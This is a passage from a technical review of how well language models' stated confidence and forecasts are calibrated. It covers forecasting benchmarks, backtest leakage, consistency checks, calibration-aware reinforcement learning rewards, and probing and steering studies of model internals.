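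Better information makes a larger difference. ForecastBench runs its own baseline models twice on the same market questions, with and without a recent market price in the prompt. On the benchmark's index, where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, Dominus finds a median score of 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, which is equivalent to lowering the Brier score by roughly 0.13. Simply repeating the price would have scored 70.9. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the price available to them, and none clearly did better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests.

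Combining forecasts helps less, at least in these experiments. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, combined ten runs of GPT-5.1 with a news search and lowered its Brier score by 6.6%, or about 0.010. In the Metaculus tournament, the top bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pro team, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, although these differences are within the noise. Adding dozens of weaker bots made the team worse. These figures come from different models and questions, so they give only a rough ranking, in which information helps most and aggregation and recalibration help much less.

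### Whose confidence a combined forecast expresses

Suppose three runs of a system give an event probabilities of 60%, 70% and 80%. The developer takes the median, 70%, and applies Platt scaling with a = 1.5 and b = 0, which raises it to 78%. None of the runs produced 78%, and the scaling depends on how earlier forecasts turned out.

Real systems have more parts. Cassi's uses several models to make forecasts and another to analyse their reasoning. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, 38% of the prize winners who answered a survey about the autumn 2025 tournament capped their forecasts. A 97% cap may reflect the developer's fear that one misread news story will ruin the score. When a forecast repeats the market price, the confidence might be better attributed to the traders, if to anyone.

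A functionalist could attribute a credence to the whole system if its final number responds to evidence and drives choices. The Hindustan Times describes a case close to this, in which the company FutureSearch bets on questions where its AI's forecast differs from the market's. But that credence would belong to a combination of models, search tools and a fitted correction, so it would not show that any one model was 78% sure. The figure can still be well calibrated, as can the average that a weather office publishes.

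### Leakage in backtests

Outcomes can take months or years to arrive, so developers often run backtests, in which a model forecasts past events as if from an earlier date. But the model may already have learned what happened, a problem that live tests avoid.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe several ways that later information can leak into tests of forecasting on past events. Date limits on searches are unreliable, since pages change without getting a new date, and a search engine may rank old pages by their later importance. A search for "wuhan" limited to the years before the pandemic prominently returned the city's Institute of Virology. A model's training data may also cover events after its official cutoff.

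The choice of questions can reveal an answer. Suppose a backtest run in 2025 includes a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question was already resolved by 2025, the answer must be no.

*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) argues that telling a model to ignore events after the forecast date fails because models can't reliably identify which of their information is too recent.

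A little leakage can distort the score a lot. Suppose that, without leakage, a model would have given a 60% chance to an event that happened, for a squared error of 0.16. If partial memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 80%, the error falls by three quarters, to 0.04. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, derive this as a general rule for forecasts that leakage pulls towards the outcome.

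They also show that the usual check, comparing scores before and after the training cutoff, can't establish how much leakage there is. Training data legitimately contains more information about the period near the cutoff, so forecasts get worse with time even without leakage. Four of five leading models showed this decline on questions that all resolved after their cutoffs. It is better to test for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff, or to compare the model with a similar one whose training data can't include the outcomes.

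### Weaknesses that live tests share

Live questions often depend on the same event. Suppose 100 questions will all resolve "yes" if one party wins an evenly balanced election and "no" otherwise. A forecaster who gives 50% on every question scores 0.25. One who gives 100% on every question scores either 0 or 1, which is a worse expected score of 0.5 but brings an even chance of ranking first. Paleka and colleagues warn that a leaderboard can reward this kind of gamble, particularly when many systems compete.

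The example is also a problem for calibration tests. Because the 100 questions contain only one independent outcome, either all or none of the events will happen. The forecaster who said 50% will therefore look miscalibrated by 50 points, even though the forecasts fitted the evidence.

The evidence is also limited because many questions take years to resolve. By August 2026, only 57 of the 90 market questions that the superforecasters had answered in July 2024 had resolved. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the resolved questions skew towards short horizons. A good record on events a month away doesn't establish calibration on events ten years away.

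The choice of questions also matters. In an early ForecastBench question pool, 3,220 of 6,402 questions came from a database of armed conflicts. Among market questions, Dominus finds that about half have a price within five points of 0% or 100%, so much of the test concerns events that traders already consider nearly settled. Performance may also differ on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found models did significantly worse on these about a year earlier.

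### Testing forecasts before the outcome

Some errors can be detected on the day of the forecast. If a forecaster gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning, someone can sell the forecaster two tickets for 60 cents each, one that pays a dollar if the first candidate wins and one that pays a dollar if the second wins. The seller collects $1.20 and pays out at most a dollar.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) measured violations of ten logical rules by the guaranteed profit someone could make by betting against the inconsistent forecasts. Among 2024 models, more consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores once events resolved. The link was strong for some rules, such as those on conditional probabilities, and weak for others. Making forecasts obey particular rules improved neither their accuracy nor their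 consistency on other rules.

Newer models still give forecasts that break the rules of probability. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) asked GPT-OSS-120B 14 related questions about each of 100 pairs of a stock and a day. By betting at the model's probabilities, a bettor could have guaranteed a profit of at least 0.1% of the stakes in 48 of the 100 pairs, and at least 1% in six. These profits are small but too large to result from rounding.

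Yuan and colleagues found larger violations in GPT-5.1's forecasts on ForecastBench questions. The probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 100%, but the typical (root-mean-square) error in the sum was about 22 percentage points. They tried several repairs and also trained a smaller model to revise related forecasts after reading the reasoning behind each one. Negative numbers in the table are improvements.

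| Repair | Change in Brier score | Change in errors in sums | Change in errors in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Platt scaling | +1.7% | +28% | +5% |
| Moving to the nearest consistent numbers | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |

A model makes an ordering error when it gives a higher probability to a narrower event, such as a team winning by at least five points, than to a broader one, such as the same team winning by at least one point.

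Platt scaling can make consistent forecasts inconsistent. Suppose three candidates have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Scaling with a = 1.5 and b = 0 gives 50%, 22% and 11%, which add up to only 83%.

Moving contradictory forecasts to the nearest consistent numbers removes the contradiction without showing which forecast was wrong. If a model gives 40% to a win by at least one point and 50% to a win by at least five, the method changes both to 45%. If the evidence supported 40% and 30%, the first forecast was right and the change made it worse. The trained model could use the reasoning to determine which forecast had better support. Without the reasoning, its improvement in the Brier score fell from 9.3% to 2.7%.

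### What incoherence implies about credences

Two rival candidates can't both have a 60% chance of winning, so if a model gives each of them that figure, at least one figure is too high for the evidence. A reader can conclude this before election day without assuming that the model believes anything.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats coherence as a precondition for reading a model's outputs as posterior distributions, meaning probabilities updated on evidence. Incoherent forecasts therefore can't accurately report the credences of a single ideally rational agent, but they could still report those of an agent that, like people, falls short of this ideal.

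The inconsistency may also come from how researchers measure the probabilities. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested whether the probabilities for a statement and its negation added up to 1 in Qwen3.8-27B, an open model. The average violation was 0.293 using first-token probabilities and 0.122 using stated confidence. Both figures came from the same weights, so at least part of the larger violation is due to the measurement method.

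A model may also have different credences in different conversations, which would fit Smolin and Wilder's finding that earlier reasoning affects later probabilities. *From Prompts to Posteriors* therefore elicits related probabilities in separate chats and within a single chat. Coherence within a single chat would be weak evidence of a stable credence, because a model that has just written 60% for an event can get 40% for its negation by subtraction. Coherence across separate chats would be stronger evidence, provided no later step had adjusted the numbers to make them consistent.

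## Training experiments: how stated confidence is made more accurate

Developers can train a model to state more accurate percentages, using the same graded answers that a calibration test uses. The training data need only include questions, answers, percentages and grades. It is harder to establish what a model learns from this training than whether its calibration improves.

### Two early results

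Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to state its chance of being right about arithmetic. They sorted addition and subtraction questions into narrow types, for example by number of digits, and measured how often GPT-3 got each type right. They then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on about 10,000 examples, each containing a question, GPT-3's own answer and its success rate on that type of question. If GPT-3 correctly answered 44% of the questions of one type, they labelled every example of that type 44%, even the ones it got right.

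The tests covered multiplication and division, and questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. The table shows Brier scores, where lower is better. The last row is calculated from the published figures for the constant above it.

| Source of the confidence | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence after training | 0.220 | 0.155 |
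| Token probability of the answer, without training | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| One constant, chosen on the training questions | 0.341 | 0.153 |
| Best possible constant for the test questions | 0.244 | 0.146 |

On questions with several right answers, stated confidence was the best of the methods tested and slightly better than assigning the same confidence to every question. On multiplication and division, it was no better. In a second comparison in the same paper, the trained model scored 0.290 and 0.127, so the details of the set-up mattered a lot. The experiment showed that training could make stated confidence informative on new kinds of arithmetic, but the gain was modest.

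Lin and colleagues also trained a version that used words instead of percentages. Labels from "lowest" to "highest" worked slightly less well than the arbitrary names John, Sam, Matt, Dan and Tom. So a model can be trained to give calibrated confidence in words unrelated to confidence, as long as the reader knows which frequencies they stand for.

The other early result came from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites it for the finding that training on instructions and human preferences harms calibration even when accuracy improves. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) describes the effect as a collapse of the model's output distribution, meaning the model puts too much probability on too few outputs. The finding concerns the probabilities the model assigns to answers, not the percentages it writes.

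Later studies found the same pattern in other models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six models before and after instruction training. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on average and expected calibration error by 13.1%, apparently in percentage points. Adding the formatting that chat services put around a conversation raised the error by another 2.7%. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B was well calibrated on MMLU before post-training and clearly overconfident after it.

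*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of one Mistral model. The original model and a version fine-tuned on example replies were better calibrated than a version also trained on preferences. The paper attributes this difference to the training objectives. Pretraining and fine-tuning penalise the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. This is a proper scoring rule, so the model does best by matching the frequencies in its training text. The preference training did not use a proper scoring rule, so nothing in it kept the probabilities accurate.

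### How a scoring rule becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model generates replies and the training makes replies with high rewards more likely. For questions with an answer key, it works like this:

1. The model generates several replies to the same question.
2. A program checks each answer against the key and calculates a reward.
3. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average for that question.
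4. It makes the tokens in above-average replies more likely and the tokens in below-average replies less likely.

The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a sound solution, and the stated confidence makes no difference. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty in a method they call RLCR. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, then

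reward = z − (q − z)².

Suppose a model gives four replies to one question. The average reward is 0.21.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 | 0.99 | +0.78 |
| Right | 0.5 | 0.75 | +0.54 |
| Wrong | 0.9 | −0.81 | −1.02 |
| Wrong | 0.3 | −0.09 | −0.30 |

Training makes both wrong replies less likely, but it discourages the one that states 0.9 confidence much more strongly than the one that states 0.3. Over many such examples, lower stated confidence becomes more common after the kinds of answers that tend to be wrong. With the usual reward, both wrong replies would have earned 0, so training would have treated the two confidence levels alike.

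One might worry that a model could earn more by giving answers that are certain to be wrong and stating 0%. Damani and colleagues prove that it can't. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected Brier penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), so its expected reward is

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

The average reward is highest when the stated confidence, q, equals the chance that the answer is right, p. The average reward is then p², so answers that are more likely to be right receive more. An answer with a 60% chance of being right receives 0.36 on average when the stated confidence is 0.6, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 receives nothing.

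Both parts of the reward are needed. With the Brier penalty alone, the 60% answer would average −0.24, and the deliberately wrong answer would score higher, at 0. The wrong answer would also score higher if the reward for being right were kept but a logarithmic penalty replaced the Brier penalty, because the 60% answer would then average about −0.07. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, so it can outweigh the reward for being right.

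Damani and colleagues here appeal to the "subjective uncertainty" of a predictor with limited information, but the result also holds if p is only the frequency of correct answers.

### Results inside and outside the training subject

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the examples so that some questions had too little evidence. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other sets, including trivia, science and mathematics. For comparison, they trained a separate model to estimate whether the first model's answers were right.

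| Training | HotpotQA: right | Calibration error | AUROC | Other sets: right | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Usual reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Usual reward plus separate model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After training with the usual reward, the model's results on HotpotQA matched those of a model that states nearly 100% confidence in every answer. Its calibration error equalled its error rate, and its AUROC was at chance. RLCR lowered the Brier score from 0.37 to 0.21 with little loss of accuracy. Stating 62% for every answer would have scored about 0.235, so most of the improvement came from lowering the average confidence and a smaller part from better distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

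The results on the other sets are better evidence of a useful skill, because the average confidence that would match accuracy differs from set to set. RLCR had the lowest calibration error on those sets, but its average gap of 21 percentage points is still large. Damani and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the model may still give high confidence to several contradictory answers.

RLCR also prompts the model to write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a percentage. Without the analysis, RLCR's calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.09. Adding the analysis to the model trained with the usual reward reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so the reward improved calibration much more than the analysis did.

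RLCR's advantage was less clear after training on mathematics. Its calibration error on mathematics questions fell from 0.26 to 0.10, but the separate model was equally well calibrated and better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. Fine-tuning on 500 example analyses before RLCR gave the best calibration on other subjects, but accuracy on those subjects was 44%, compared with 51% for RLCR alone.

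Other researchers have since changed the reward. DCPO, described in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), trains the reasoning and the confidence separately. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses confidence that the model states about its reasoning. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) calibrates sampling agreement instead of a stated percentage. It rewards right answers for agreeing with the other answers to the same question and wrong answers for disagreeing with them. The choice of reward can also determine the direction of the remaining errors. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared a range of rewards designed to resist exploitation, and found that those at one end tended to leave models relatively overconfident and those at the other end relatively underconfident.

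### Numbers that a model rarely tries

Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence percentages that a model produces. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, from September 2026, finds that this seriously limits methods like RLCR. The "confidence prior" in the title is the distribution of a model's stated confidence before this training. In samples from three reasoning models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B, fewer than 5% of replies had a stated confidence below 0.5. Wrong answers clustered at the same few high values as right ones.

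The paper proves that training pushes a model towards a given confidence in proportion to how often the model already states it. Suppose that 40% of a model's answers to some kind of question are right, so the reward favours stating 0.4, and that the model only ever states 0.95 or 0.4. If it states 0.4 in one reply in a hundred, training can rarely reinforce it, and the push towards 0.4 is about 25 times weaker than if the model stated both equally often.

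During RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's calibration error fell but its AUROC didn't rise. The model mostly shifted between a few high percentages, which brought its average confidence in line with its accuracy. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. In the final mathematics tests, however, the trained model had an average AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.72 for the untrained model.

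CalibSFT, the proposed repair, adds a round of fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The researchers sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target confidence halfway between the success rate on that question and the answer's own grade (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 20 of the 50 answers are right, the success rate is 0.4, so right answers get a target of 0.7 and wrong answers 0.2. The average target is still 0.4. Because 61% of the targets would be 0 or 1, the researchers select equal numbers of examples for every target value. The model learns to state the target confidence after all the answers, but to imitate the reasoning only from the right ones.

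The repair helped with all five reinforcement learning methods in the study. With RLCR, calibration error fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other subjects, and accuracy rose slightly. AUROC on other subjects rose only from 0.69 to 0.71, so the repair did more to make confidence match accuracy than to identify which answers were wrong.

### What ten models learned about their own accuracy

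*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) examines what a model learns when it is trained to predict its own accuracy. The experiments used ten small open-weight models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. The models had to make each prediction before answering and could not write out any reasoning.

Their measure of accuracy was the probability that the original model gave to the right option. They compared it with a measure of how concentrated the model's probabilities were on a single option:

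concentration = 1 − H / ln M.

M is the number of options, and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when all the options are equal. With four options, the two measures can differ greatly:

| Model's probabilities | Accuracy | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| 97% on the right option, 1% on each of the others | 0.97 | 0.88 |
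| 97% on one wrong option, 1% on each of the others | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 25% on each option | 0.25 | 0 |

Before training, the models' stated percentages had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73, but the two figures aren't quite comparable. Yax and colleagues read the later probabilities from a probe added to the network, so these are elicited probabilities, not confidence stated in text. The training also left these versions of the models unable to answer questions, so the researchers compared the trained versions' predictions with the original models' answers.

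All the test questions came from categories left out of the training data. On medical questions, the trained Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated more strongly with concentration (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The predictions were far too high on many questions where the model consistently chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, they correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with concentration (0.84).

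Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how close the test questions were to the training questions. The arithmetic test used easy multiplication, and the training data included easy addition and harder multiplication. The medical test used whole specialties missing from the training data, such as ophthalmology. When they tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the predictions again followed concentration more closely than they followed accuracy. Across 38,581 test questions, predictions tended to be closer to concentration when the question was further from the training data.

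The arithmetic questions, which provide most of the evidence that predictions can follow accuracy on new questions, were also unusually similar to one another. A test with near and distant questions from one varied subject would better separate the effect of distance from the effect of this similarity.

The probe's predictions began to follow concentration early in training. For science and medicine, they later followed accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but not on the test questions. When the researchers attached the probe to the middle of the network instead of the end, the predictions still followed concentration but lost most of their advantage on arithmetic.

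Yax and colleagues describe stated confidence that follows how concentrated a model's probabilities are as a first-person form of metacognition, in which the model reads how concentrated its "beliefs" are. They compare confidence that follows accuracy to the judgment of an outside observer who learns the model's record on particular topics. The measurements only require that the network gives some options more probability than others.

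### A failed plan and a later rescue

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (April 2026) tried to train Gemma 3 4B to state in one reply a confidence level that would otherwise take ten samples to estimate. The researcher counted how many of the model's ten answers to each trivia question were correct and converted the count into a target from 5% to 95%. The study presents this target as the model's agreement with itself, but it measures accuracy, which can't be computed from the samples without an answer key. Ten identical wrong answers got a target of 5%, although their agreement was 100%.

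The preregistered plan trained the model only on questions where its most common answer was right, so that it would not learn from wrong answers. This left 1,107 of 2,000 questions, most with a target confidence of 95%. The trained model stated high confidence almost every time. Its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy from 57% to 50%. By the rules set in advance, the result was negative and the study should have stopped.

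After the first attempt failed, the researcher removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions. AUROC then rose to 0.774 on new trivia questions. Training with the targets shuffled at random between questions gave an AUROC of 0.501, so learning the format of the reply doesn't explain the gain. The improvement is still exploratory and needs replication, because the researcher chose the change after seeing why the first attempt had failed.

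Nearly all the stated percentages were now either 5% or 95%. Answers given 5% were right 22% of the time, and answers given 95% were right 77% of the time, so both figures were off by about 18 points. The model had learned to sort its answers into a less accurate group and a more accurate one. Replacing 5% with 22% and 95% with 77% would largely fix the calibration on similar questions, but accuracy, which had dropped, would still be about 50%. AUROC on MMLU, which was not in the training data, rose only from 0.535 to 0.616.

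### Reporting something already there, or building a new predictor

Training may succeed because the model already contains a signal related to whether its answers are right and learns to put it into words. Training may instead build a new predictor from the graded examples, for instance one based on which topics the model usually gets wrong.

Several results suggest that the models already contained a signal of whether their answers were right before they were trained to state confidence. Lin and colleagues found that GPT-3 was almost as well calibrated with 50 examples in its prompt as after fine-tuning on thousands. Fifty examples are probably too few to learn from scratch how hard each kind of arithmetic is. In the Gemma study, a simple probe of the model's internal activity before confidence training separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of up to 0.837, better than the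 percentages the model stated after training. The concentration that Yax and colleagues studied is a property of the model's existing answer probabilities, and predictions based on it appeared early and carried over to new subjects.

Other results suggest that training creates a new predictor. In Yax and colleagues' experiments, models learned to follow accuracy where it differs from concentration only later, and could do so only on questions close to the training questions. Simple clues may also explain part of Lin and colleagues' result. They fitted a statistical model that used only the number of digits, the operation and the number format. On questions with several right answers, its Brier score was 0.297, nearly the same as the 0.290 for GPT-3's stated confidence in that comparison. On multiplication and division, GPT-3 was clearly better, at 0.127 against 0.177.

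A more direct test is to train one model to predict its own behaviour and another to predict the first model's behaviour from the same data. If the first model has useful information that the second lacks, it should predict better. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such advantage when models predicted how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found no systematic advantage when models with 3 to 72 billion parameters predicted whether their own answers were correct. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) reports as an initial finding that probes of a model's own activity predicted its correctness little or no better than probes of other models did.

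These results weaken the case for private self-knowledge, but they don't rule out that each model already had a signal about its own mistakes. If the same questions are hard for both models, each could use that signal to predict the other's mistakes. Questions that only one model gets right are a better test, because shared difficulty can't explain accurate predictions about them.

Training probably does both, in proportions that depend on the training data and the question. Calibration can improve either way, because the reward depends only on the percentage and the grade. It can improve even when discrimination gets worse. On subjects outside its training, CalibSFT without reinforcement learning lowered calibration error from 0.47 to 0.25, while AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.61.

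Lin and colleagues argued that if GPT-3 were well calibrated on diverse questions after training, it would be unlikely to be misrepresenting its confidence. But training could produce equally good calibration by building a new predictor, without the model reporting any confidence it had before.

The two explanations also predict different mistakes. If stated confidence reflects how concentrated the model's answers are, the model will be overconfident wherever it consistently gives the same wrong answer. If it instead reflects accuracy learned for certain topics, the model may avoid this overconfidence on those topics but not on unfamiliar ones. Tests after training should therefore include both unfamiliar topics and questions to which the model consistently gives the same wrong answer, with separate results for each.

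## Studies of what inside the model the stated confidence follows

If training can teach a model to put an existing signal into words, researchers should be able to find that signal before training. In models with public weights, they can record the network's internal numbers, alter them and see whether the stated confidence changes.

### Probes and steering

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers, usually thousands, for every token. These numbers are called activations. A probe is a small formula that predicts something from them. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. To build a probe for correctness, researchers record activations on many graded questions and choose weights that give high totals for right answers and low totals for wrong ones. They then test the probe on new questions.

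The weights also define a direction. Suppose a network had only two activations and a probe gave them weights of 0.8 and 0.6. Raising the activations by 0.8 and 0.6 would raise the total by 1. Raising the first by 0.6 and lowering the second by 0.8 would leave the total unchanged, because that change is perpendicular to the probe's direction. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how closely they align. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

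A probe can show that the activations contain some information, but the network may not use it. In steering experiments, researchers test whether it does by adding a direction to the activations while the model is running. If the stated percentage rises, that direction affects stated confidence.

A probe may also detect something that any reader could find in the text. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied replies that had not stated an answer within their first 48 tokens. A probe of the model's activations predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a simple classifier that used the words of the prompt and the reply so far. But across questions, predictions from the activations were no better than those of a fine-tuned language model given the same words.

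### Two directions in one network

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) used both tools on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Their questions came from MATH (mathematics problems), MMLU, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. They measured accuracy on each question over 50 attempts. They fitted an accuracy probe to activations from a prompt that asked only for an answer, and a confidence probe to activations from a prompt that asked only how likely the model was to answer correctly.

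In Qwen2.5-7B before instruction training, the accuracy probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy, even though the prompt did not mention confidence. On test questions, the probes explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence. But the two probes' directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04 in every layer.

Miao and Ungar call the accuracy information in the activations well calibrated. More precisely, a probe fitted to graded answers can compute calibrated probabilities from the activations. A direction in the activations is not calibrated until someone decides what frequency each value along it stands for.

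Perpendicular directions can still carry related information, just as taller people tend to be heavier even though a graph plots height and weight on perpendicular axes. Two random directions among thousands of activations would also be expected to have a cosine near zero. Miao and Ungar therefore ran further tests on sets of ten directions for each quantity. After they removed the accuracy directions, the confidence probe kept at least 96% of its predictive power. When they removed the confidence directions instead, the accuracy probe kept between 72% and 96%, depending on the layer. These tests are better evidence than the cosine that the network represents the two quantities mostly separately.

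The relationship also depended on the prompt. Miao and Ungar calculated a second pair of directions, one for confidence and one for accuracy, by subtracting the average activations for low cases from those for high cases. The cosine between these directions reached +0.26 when the prompt asked only for confidence, and fell as low as −0.63 when it asked for confidence and a solution together. They call this "reasoning contamination", but in their published prompt the model gives the percentage before solving the problem, and they recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The request to solve the problem may have caused the change, but the reasoning could not have caused it because it had not happened yet.

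### Steering stated confidence towards accuracy

To find a steering direction, Miao and Ungar added notes to the confidence prompt, such as an instruction to give most problems less than 20%. They then compared the model's activations when it gave high and low percentages for the same question. Adding the resulting direction to Mistral's activations raised its average stated confidence on MATH from 65% to 99%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 23%. A direction calculated from MATH also worked on the other three sets, although the effect was much smaller in Qwen. Because the notes differed between the high and low cases, the direction may partly reflect obedience to an instruction to give a low number.

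They then used the accuracy probe to choose how much to steer the model on each question. If the probe predicted 30% accuracy, they applied the amount of steering that had produced an average stated confidence of 30% on earlier questions. The table shows expected calibration error on MATH, in percentage points.

| Model | Before steering | After steering | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 3.7 | 4.0 times |
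| Mistral-7B | 35.1 | 3.3 | 10.6 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 10.7 | 3.4 times |

Miao and Ungar describe this as a four- to sevenfold improvement, which doesn't quite match their figures. Each steered percentage is an average over 50 replies, so a single reply could be considerably less accurate.

They conclude that miscalibration is "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". The results show that the activations held useful information that was missing from the stated percentages. But the probe supplied that information, and steering only made the model output a number close to the probe's prediction. A developer could get the same benefit by printing the probe's prediction beside the answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the steered model had begun to report its own assessment.

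### Storing confidence before anyone asks for it

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) investigates when a model computes the confidence it states. The researchers mainly used Gemma 3 27B, made by their employer, Google DeepMind. Their prompt contained, in order, a question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, a request for a confidence level and a final colon. Activations at the line break can depend on the question and answer but not on the request, because at each point the network uses only the text so far. If those activations already determine the confidence, the model must have computed it before the request.

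Steering at the line break changed the stated confidence. Steering at the colon did too, but in later layers. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect. Copying line-break activations from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence case about a different question lowered the stated confidence, although the question and answer in the prompt were unchanged. Copying them from another high-confidence case did not lower it, so the activations carried something specific to confidence.

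The researchers then blocked particular routes through the network. With a shorter prompt, blocking the route from the line break to the colon changed the first token of the confidence figure in about 21% of cases. Blocking the direct route from the question and answer to the colon changed it in about 10%, no more than a control did. Kumaran and colleagues infer that the model gathers information from the answer, stores it at the line break and retrieves it for the colon. They think this is the main route but not the only one, which fits the modest effect of blocking it.

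The model stores more than the answer's token probability. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the line-break activations explained a further 38%. The researchers conclude that the model makes a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. This may be right, but stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones than the average token log-probability, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. Some of the extra information may affect the stated percentage but be unrelated to whether the answer is right.

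The experiments also show why a probe needs a causal test. Probes could detect correctness at several positions where changing the activations did not affect the stated confidence.

### Components that raise confidence in wrong answers

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of the network that produce high confidence in wrong answers. They tested two instruction-tuned models with 3 billion parameters each, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2, on PopQA (factual questions), MMLU and NQOpen (questions from Google searches). The models answered each question and then gave a confidence from 0 to 99.

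For each wrong answer, the researchers made a second version of the conversation with the correct answer in its place. They measured how strongly the model favoured high numbers over low ones in each version, and kept the cases where the correct answer sharply lowered that preference. Then they traced which connections between components accounted for the difference. Removing 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers on PopQA and NQOpen. Most of the important components were in the middle and later layers, and at least eight of the top ten were the same across question sets.

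A control experiment on Qwen showed that these components do not respond to an answer being wrong. The researchers replaced the model's wrong answers on PopQA with four kinds of substitute. One question asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, and the model had answered "architect".

| Substitute | Example | Change in preference for high numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | politician | −8.50 |
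| Correct answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated answer | board game | −8.68 |

Every substitute lowered the preference by about the same amount, so in these cases confidence depended on whether the answer was the one the model had given. Zhao and colleagues write that "the model is confident in what it said, not in what is true". In non-mental terms, these components raise the stated confidence for the model's own answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. The finding doesn't cover all wrong answers, because the researchers had selected cases in which the correct answer lowered confidence. In cases where the correct answer raised confidence, they found a different set of components, and the two sets had none of their top ten in common.

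Steering the top ten components lowered Llama's calibration error on PopQA from 0.570 to 0.020. Slightly weaker steering left a larger calibration error, 0.063, but gave a better Brier score, 0.146 instead of 0.161. The answers were the same in both conditions, so the stronger steering probably made the percentages worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Platt scaling needs no access to the network's activations, and when the researchers fitted it to half of the questions, its calibration error on the other half was 0.008.

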